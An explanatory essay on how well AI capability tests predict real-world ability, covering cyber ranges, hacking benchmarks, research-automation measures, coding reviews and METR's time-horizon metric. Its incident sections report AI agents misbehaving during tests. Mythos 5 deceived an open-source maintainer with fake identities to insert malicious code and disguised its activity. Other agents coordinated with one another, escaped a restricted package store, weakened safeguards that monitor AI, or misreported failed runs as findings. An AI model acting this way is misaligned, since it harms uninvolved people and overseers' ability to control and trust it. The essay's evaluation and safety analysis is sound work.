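Someone attacking a company usually has to get into one machine, search it for a way into the next, and repeat this until they reach something valuable. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several kinds of operating system and a realistic layout. It divides an attack into steps and counts how many a model completes, so even a failed attempt gives some information.

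The Last Ones, a 32-step range, simulates a small company with weak defences. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If both versions were equally good, the later one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time.

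AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, that is strong evidence of a success rate above about 78% under those conditions.

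The test conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests, so the result does not apply to the public product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. However much the error helped, more networks would be worth attacking if an attack on a whole network cost $50.

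Removing the planted route made the test more convincing, since the model could not succeed by guessing what a designer had in mind, but it also made partial progress harder to score. Testers who plant a route can list its steps in advance, but a model that finds its own route may skip some of those steps or take others that nobody listed. Scores based only on whether a model solved the range rose from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, the kind of jump that Open Philanthropy had hoped a continuous scale would prevent.

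### Current products with no planted flaw

The security company Irregular tests models on real, up-to-date software and hardware. Its FrontierCyber suite gives a model an objective without anyone knowing in advance whether the model can achieve it. One such objective is changing data the model should not be able to change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on tests run with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

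In the process, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Because the vulnerable software is already in use, there is no need to argue about whether the test resembles reality. Finding such flaws is about as close as a hacking test can come to what Open Philanthropy called a consequential task.

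A failure is harder to interpret in FrontierCyber than in a puzzle, where the model has missed a solution that exists. The product in a FrontierCyber challenge may have no flaw that leads to the objective. Irregular therefore sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions fit the results poorly.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
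| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Models may find different things difficult than human experts do, or the products may have varied unpredictably. Either way, progress from Medium to Hard on this scale does not show that a model has become more dangerous. The Elite level can still distinguish current models from more capable ones. Irregular adds that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

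Exploiting a real flaw may still fall short of a complete attack. GPT-6 Astra broke into the engine that runs web-page code in a common browser, but the testers had turned off the sandbox, which normally contains such a break-in. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed another flaw to get past it.

The table below shows early and later results on these tests. Scores are not comparable between rows because the tasks and the rules for success differ.

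| Test | What the model attacks | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 puzzles | 17.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Nearly all, with 30 attempts each (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws | 17.5% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended simulated network | 3 of 10 runs (Claude Mythos Preview) | 6 of 10 runs (a later version) |
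| Zero Energy | A simulated network with stronger security | No runs (GPT-5.6 Sol) | All 12 runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| FrontierCyber | Current products | 34 of 226 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 86 of 226 (GPT-6 Astra) |

### What a missing defender leaves out

Stronger passwords and better settings make a network harder to enter, but they don't react to an attacker as a security team does. The team can notice unusual activity, cut off a machine, change stolen passwords and look for other places where the intruder may be hiding. An attacker who expects this has to work slowly and quietly, and skip some attempts that would attract attention. When no one is watching, a model can try everything at full speed, and it loses only time when an attempt fails.

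A small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose a model can reliably complete all 32 steps of a range, but a defender has an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. The model would finish about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). With a 1% chance per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. A perfect score on an undefended range is compatible with both figures, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against a competent security team.

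Alongside FrontierCyber, Irregular ran smaller tests of separate skills. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. An overall hacking score would have hidden that one of the skills an attacker needs had barely improved.

Defenders may still not be safe, because many organisations have no one watching at night, and an attack that takes five hours may be over before anyone reads the alert. Adding defenders to a range would also create measurement problems. Human defenders vary in skill and get tired, which makes scores less reproducible, while an automated defender is only as realistic as its designers make it. The most informative design would probably run the same range with and without a defender and report the two scores separately.

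### Attacks in the real world

Criterion validity requires comparing test results with something outside the test, and such evidence has begun to appear for hacking. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers used agent software originally made for authorised security testing, combined with cheap downloadable models or access bought from illegal resellers.

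*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that attackers using AI worked faster than people without it, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and spent little to operate at scale. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the hacking tools that the agents ran gave them nothing a typical attacker didn't already have. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

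These attacks resemble BountyBench's Exploit task, which relies on known flaws, much more than FrontierCyber's search for new ones. Their main advantage was that they could be tried cheaply on many targets, which none of the benchmarks measures. A model that breaks into 1% of the companies it tries, at $1 per attempt, could do a great deal of harm while scoring close to zero on any test that reports a success rate.

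The timing fits the test results only loosely. In September, as models were setting records, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. As of 3 November, experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's report three weeks later doesn't necessarily contradict this. If attackers switch to AI tools for attacks they would have made anyway, AI-assisted attacks will increase but the total number of attacks won't.

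The figures also come from different models. AISI and Irregular tested the leading commercial models with their safeguards off, while most of the models attackers used were probably weaker ones that anyone can download. High scores for the leading models may have been an early sign of what weaker models could soon do, but a single rise in attacks isn't enough to establish how long weaker models take to catch up.

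Finally, the NCSC can only count attacks that somebody noticed. It described the agents' activity as noisy and therefore easy to detect, which agrees with Irregular's finding that evasion was the weak point. But quiet attacks are less likely to be reported, so known attacks will tend to look noisy whatever the true mix. The agency warned that future tools might put more effort into stealth. After the Zero Energy result, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

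### When a test reached real people

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had left the agents' internet access open so they could download tools, as an attacker would, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes the testers were reading the agent's records, and within about an hour they had stopped all the runs.

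In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

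AISI stressed that no agent had broken out of its secure environment. The agents used a connection the testers had deliberately given them, and nobody had told them not to deceive people or act against outside systems. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible within the agent's limits. That can't be the full explanation, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that its targets were real.

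The incident also weakened the test's validity. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, although calculating a success rate normally assumes that they are. A later agent might have solved the range thanks to an earlier agent's work, in which case its success would have shown less about its own ability. Failure in the runs with faulty instructions would have been an equally misleading sign of ability.

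Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, according to Martin. In one case, Siddik reports, agents in an OpenAI test reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Anthropic's three incidents, the prompt described an outside contractor's test environment as an offline simulation, but it was connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to radio station WDEZ.

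AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes made before testing resumed. AISI tightened control over which parts of the internet agents can reach, introduced live monitoring of tests, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. Testers now have to justify internet access in each case, and AISI assumes from the start that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

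### How much realism to give up

Open internet access made AISI's range more realistic in one respect, since real attackers have it too. Real attackers also deceive people, and a test that blocks all outside contact can't measure how well a model would do that. If a contained model fails because the only way in was to trick an employee, its low score is poor evidence that it couldn't break into a real company. Containment therefore weakens tests mainly when they are meant to rule out a capability.

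In AISI's case the risk far outweighed the benefit of realism. The agents needed the internet to download tools, which testers can provide from a store of approved copies. Deception can be studied on volunteers, as METR did with its phishing task, or on simulated employees, although these may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. The maintainer of the open-source project had not agreed to take part. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

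However, a store of approved tools does not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's test had restricted agents to an internal store of software packages, and according to Siddik the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in that system. This risk of escape is unique to hacking tests, because the barriers that contain the model are software, and the test measures how well the model can break software. A model capable enough to require the most realistic test is also the most likely to escape. Physically separating the test from the internet would be safer, but it would make tests slower to set up and impossible to run on a model that the developer keeps on its own servers.

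Researchers can also use simulation to study the behaviour that caused the trouble. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulated tests GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, the outside code that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These tests put nobody outside them at risk, but a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), treated the July events as evidence about how models respect limits during long tasks in general. A simulation can reproduce that behaviour only if the model behaves as it would in a real task.

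## Tests of AI research ability compared with real research work

Tests of AI research ability are easier to check against real work than tests of biology or hacking, which have to stop short of the real harm. The people who design tests of AI research ability do AI research themselves, and many now give part of it to the models they test, so they can compare a model's score with how well it does a colleague's job.

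### Why automated research counts as a danger

AI research ability could cause harm indirectly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI systems, which then speed up development further. If this happened quickly, models might become dangerous in biology or hacking before anyone had tested them or built safeguards. Research agents also work inside AI companies, close to the systems meant to control them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

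*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

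Even a very high score on a research test would not show how much faster AI will advance. Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If building takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if building were instant, the project would go at most twice as fast. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures, and adds that computing power is another limit. As of August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents produced.

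### RE-Bench and equal time budgets

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, was an early attempt to compare AI agents with human experts at research engineering, the practical work of building and improving AI systems. Its tasks are open-ended, so a better solution earns a higher score. Human experts did the same tasks with the same time budgets, which makes the scores easier to interpret than a percentage alone. RE-Bench has much of what Open Philanthropy had asked for a year earlier, including a continuous scale and tasks from a real profession.

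Giving the agent and the person equal time is fair, but the winner may depend on how much time they get. An agent can write and try many versions of a program while a person is still reading the code, but a person with better ideas may overtake it later. A claim that a model "beats experts" at such a task is therefore incomplete without the time limit.

Scored tasks also leave out some of the hardest parts of research. Somebody has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as an improvement. In Epoch AI's terms, these tasks cover building and running much better than deciding what to work on or working out what a surprising result means.

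Newer benchmarks are meant to be closer to real work. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents in real researchers' sessions and workspaces. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, one of which is recursive self-improvement.

### Models at Epoch AI's own jobs

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and attempted each task once without human help.

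The score is the share of items a model meets on a list of what Epoch AI expects from a human employee. At 100%, Epoch AI would be willing to hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65%, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a further round, which the group published in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

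Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The two measures agreed fairly well about the leading models in October, but not in November.

| Models | Epoch AI's index | Epoch AI's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (October) | 166 and 169 | 65% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | About level | 82% and 65% |

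One reason for the November gap may be that a single index hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Kan and colleagues similarly ranked the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on GDPx but called it bad at software engineering. A company that wants to know whether a model can speed up AI research should care more about the software score than the overall score.

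Chance may also explain part of the gap. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, then with 11 tasks, as in October, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, as large as the gap. The November result is a good reason not to assume that models with equal index scores are equally useful at work, but it is weak evidence of how much these two differ.

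No model met the standard on any of the 11 tasks, but a model that could do acceptable work 10% of the time would still fail all of them about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31) if it had only one attempt at each. The choice of tasks matters even more. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that models can do, the models will fail all the remaining tasks, however much of the job they now do.

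A single mistake can make a report worthless even if it meets most of the items on a list, so a score of 65% also does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to replacing an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

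Epoch AI's staff, who know best what the job requires, graded the work by hand. But they may recognise a model's work, and they have a personal interest in whether it can replace their own. Mixing human and AI work and hiding which is which would reduce the risk of biased grading. Some of the grading criteria are also specific to Epoch AI. Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered chart that did not follow the house style. Those flaws matter to a publisher of charts but have little to do with whether a model could speed up AI research.

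The research tasks are closer to the threat model. In November, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These are weaknesses in design and analysis, the phases that a test with a ready-made score covers least. Hong also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about using models as graders.

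### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI has a much larger sample, drawn from the requests its researchers make to coding agents. Its follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finished these tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

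Success also varied by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI estimated these rates separately from the October figure of 46%, so they don't form a range around it.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could raise the success rate substantially even if the agents didn't improve. For example, the rate would be 25% if researchers delegated only the code-writing tasks, but 46% if 39% of their requests were about watching training runs. OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in agents' monitoring work between January and August, but also that researchers were delegating longer and more complex tasks, which would lower the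 success rate. The rise from 23% to 46% is probably due partly to better agents, but those two numbers aren't enough to determine how much the agents improved.

The grader was an AI agent, which OpenAI described in September as an "agentic classifier". It looked for evidence of how each task had turned out, and the results left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If it could judge only 60 of 100 tasks and half of those had succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the other 40. Tasks with a clear outcome may also be easier for agents, because an agent can check its own progress the way the classifier does. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports may not match.

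The length of each task is also an estimate. If the estimates are too high for some kinds of work, agents will seem to succeed at longer tasks than they really do.

Success with human help also matters for the threat model. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a correction every few hours can't replace a researcher (automation), but it may let one researcher do the work of several (uplift). A company could make much faster progress through uplift alone. Epoch AI's study allowed no help, so it measured only automation.

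OpenAI has reason to present its progress favourably to investors and customers, but it reported the low rates along with the high ones and warned readers against the simplest interpretation of the trend. The bigger problem is that nobody outside the company can examine the tasks.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Most coding benchmarks use automated tests to check whether a program behaves as it should after the model changes it. In a real project, a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, also decides whether to merge the change into the main version. Maintainers care about things that tests rarely check, such as whether the code is easy to understand, documented and likely to cause trouble later.

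METR compared the two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's changes passed the projects' tests about 38% of the time, but none was good enough to merge as it stood. METR estimated that the changes that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a person would have spent on the whole task. So the model's work was useful, but the automatic score overstated how much of it was finished.

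In a larger study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The changes were answers to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

METR also had the maintainers review the original human solutions, which the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68%. Maintainers' judgments are therefore inconsistent, and a model exactly as good as those human programmers would score about 68%, not 100%. METR adjusted for this, so a model whose changes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Without the human solutions for comparison, the models would have looked much worse than they were.

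The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer whose change is rejected usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR did not claim that its models would have been unable to do this. The study shows that the automatic score overstated how often the first version was acceptable, but not that the models couldn't have produced acceptable code.

Benchmark designers have since tried to grade by the stricter standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, scores changes by whether a maintainer would merge them, which is closer to real work than passing tests. The best result in Anthropic's comparison in November was 49.1%, by its own Claude Fable 5.2. But Cognition sells a coding agent and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in the scores. The benchmark's predictions also still need to be checked against maintainers'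 actual decisions.

### Whether developers work faster

Even code that a maintainer accepts may not save time. A developer has to explain the task, wait for the result, read it and correct it, which can take longer than writing the code without AI.

METR tested how AI affects real software work in a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the trial they expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

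This was a striking failure of criterion validity. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models on coding benchmarks at the time. But the developers were experts working on large projects they already understood, where an assistant has least to add. The result is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code, and no evidence about the agents of late 2026.

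The developers' mistaken beliefs about their own speed may be METR's more lasting finding. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. This is evidence that researchers value the agents highly, but weaker evidence of how much the agents speed up their work, since METR's developers were wrong even about whether AI tools sped them up or slowed them down.

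METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

The estimates are probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial missed much of the benefit of AI. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered its data only weak evidence of how much, and decided to redesign the experiment. As AI tools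 become more useful, the results of such trials will matter more, but the trials will be harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

### Small, private and hard to repeat

These comparisons show that a benchmark score is poor evidence of how much unaided work a model can do, unless someone has checked what that score has meant in practice. The scores may still be useful for comparing models. As with the biology tests, establishing criterion validity would require results for many models. Epoch AI's two rounds are a start, but they involve only a few models.

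Defenders of benchmarks can reply that real work is a poor standard. The samples from Epoch AI and METR are small, and OpenAI can't publish its researchers' requests without revealing what they are working on. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark and find its mistakes, but they can't check OpenAI's 46%. Real work also changes from month to month, so two results from the same company may cover different jobs.

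That is a strong argument for keeping benchmarks, but some of these weaknesses could be reduced. An outside auditor could take a random sample of OpenAI's delegated tasks and have people grade them without knowing what the classifier had decided. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% would be about 10 percentage points, precise enough to show whether the classifier was badly wrong. The auditor would need access to the tasks, but they could otherwise stay secret.

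OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of their progress towards self-improvement. For their figures to be comparable, companies would have to agree on what counts as a task, as help and as success. Even then, the share of tasks that agents complete would be only a proxy for what matters, which is how much sooner the agents make the next model arrive. OpenAI acknowledges that measures closer to research progress are harder to develop and validate than counts of code or experiments.

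## Measuring capability by the length of tasks: the time horizon

When OpenAI reported how often its agents finished researchers' tasks, it sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. METR had already built a scale on that idea. In March 2024 it published a draft protocol for judging whether an AI agent could do serious harm by carrying out long tasks on its own. METR wanted the score to be "continuous" and "evenly-spaced", so that it would rise gradually and each step up would mean the same gain in capability. A developer could then say how far a model was below a danger level, and estimate how much closer a given increase in computing power would bring the next model.

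### The 2024 formula

The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, such as a quick piece of research, and each later level covers tasks four times as long as those in the level below. Level 6 covers tasks of 64 to 256 hours. One of them is to find a flaw in a network, write a worm (a program that spreads by itself) to exploit it, and take control of the network's machines.

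Testers work out the model's average success rate at each level and add up the averages to get a total, L. They then convert L into a length of time in hours, H:

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds at rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and fails everything longer.

L = 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34

H = 4^3.34 / 60 ≈ 1.7 hours

Each level has the same weight however many tasks it contains, so an agent that can do only short tasks can't raise its score by doing more of them, the way it could on a benchmark that reports the share of tasks completed.

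The formula can still mislead. Another of METR's sample models fails 30% of the tasks that take several minutes but completes 20% of the month-long ones, and its time horizon comes out at 2.8 hours. METR told testers to distrust scores based on that pattern. The two highest levels had only one or two tasks, so a single lucky result could change the score a lot. For example, if a level has two tasks and the model has memorised the answer to one, L rises by 0.5 and H doubles.

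### Fitting a curve

METR changed the calculation in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is now the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty and has little to do with how long the model works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish several times faster than people.

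The tasks come from RE-Bench, from a larger collection called HCAST, and from a set of short software tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or computer security, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. An agent then tries each task six times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve that METR fits to the results as

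ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At p = 0.8 the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

In August 2025 GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine the curve's parameters, α (about 4.0) and β (about 0.56). The curve predicts success on 86% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks. The 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report that figure, because measuring it accurately would take many more very short tasks.

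The two methods agree fairly well for a model like this. Putting the curve's predictions for a typical task at each level into the 2024 formula gives GPT-5 a score of about 2.4 hours.

A 50% success rate could mean that a model always completes half of the tasks of that length, or that it completes each of them half the time. METR's results were in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Someone who needs just one success, such as a thief, therefore gains less from repeated attempts than one would expect from the 50% rate.

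### The doubling time and the latest values

METR first reported that the longest horizon among leading models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated a shorter doubling time of 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) for the period since 2023.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
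| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others come from the January update. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR corrected a calculation mistake in March, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours. Metavert gives the doubling time in METR's later fit as 129 days (104 to 158).

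On 20 November 2026 METR published a further update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

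The rate of growth is much better established than any single horizon. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to about 15 months of progress at 129 days per doubling. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts. The rate is steadier partly because some errors affect all the horizons equally. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but they would still double at the same rate. An error that grew with task length would change the rate. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible cause of such an error, that METR had given the harder tasks to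 more skilled people.

Changing the tasks does affect the trend. In the January update, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of these models had changed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the old and new horizons of seven models on a logarithmic scale and estimates a slope of 1.206 (1.021 to 1.390). On that estimate, two models whose old horizons differed by a factor of 2 would differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new scale. The update therefore stretched the scale as well as shifting it, though seven models are too few to measure the stretch precisely. Anyone who joins old and new values into a single line may mistake some of that stretching for faster progress.

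### Sudden jumps and smooth scales

Open Philanthropy had asked for continuous scales because scores on several benchmarks had risen quickly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from how researchers score the tests. When they scored arithmetic answers by how far they were from the correct string of symbols, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, performance improved gradually with model size.

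Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. Judged by its pass rate alone, the model seems to go from nearly useless to dependable, although its reliability on each step has only gone from good to very good.

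The jump in the pass rate is still real, because the danger can change just as sharply. If a harm requires all ten steps, raising a model's success rate per step from 80% to 99% raises its chance of causing the harm from about one in ten to about nine in ten. Testers need the step rate because it rises early enough to serve as a warning, and the completion rate because the harm depends on it. Active Site's laboratory trial in biology found a similar split. Progress through the steps suggested a benefit from AI that completion rates did not show.

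Neither number can be calculated from the other alone. The 11% figure assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt. If the model detects every mistake and can retry each step once, its reliability per step rises from 80% to 96%, and it finishes the task about 66% of the time. It can't retry if a network defender cuts off its access after the first mistake.

The time horizon rises smoothly for a different reason. METR marks most tasks as passed or failed, but the tasks range in length from seconds to many hours, so an improving model passes a few more at a time. If a fixed risk of error per minute were the only obstacle, halving that risk would double the horizon, and steady gains in reliability would produce exponential growth. The 80% horizon would also be about a third of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, so accumulating errors can't be the only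 thing that makes tasks difficult.

A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes in individual tasks. On a curve as gradual as GPT-5's, the horizon must double nearly eight times for average success at tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%, which takes almost three years at 129 days per doubling. But the average rises partly because newer models always complete particular tasks that earlier models always failed. A developer worried about one chain of actions may therefore get much less warning than they would expect from the chart.

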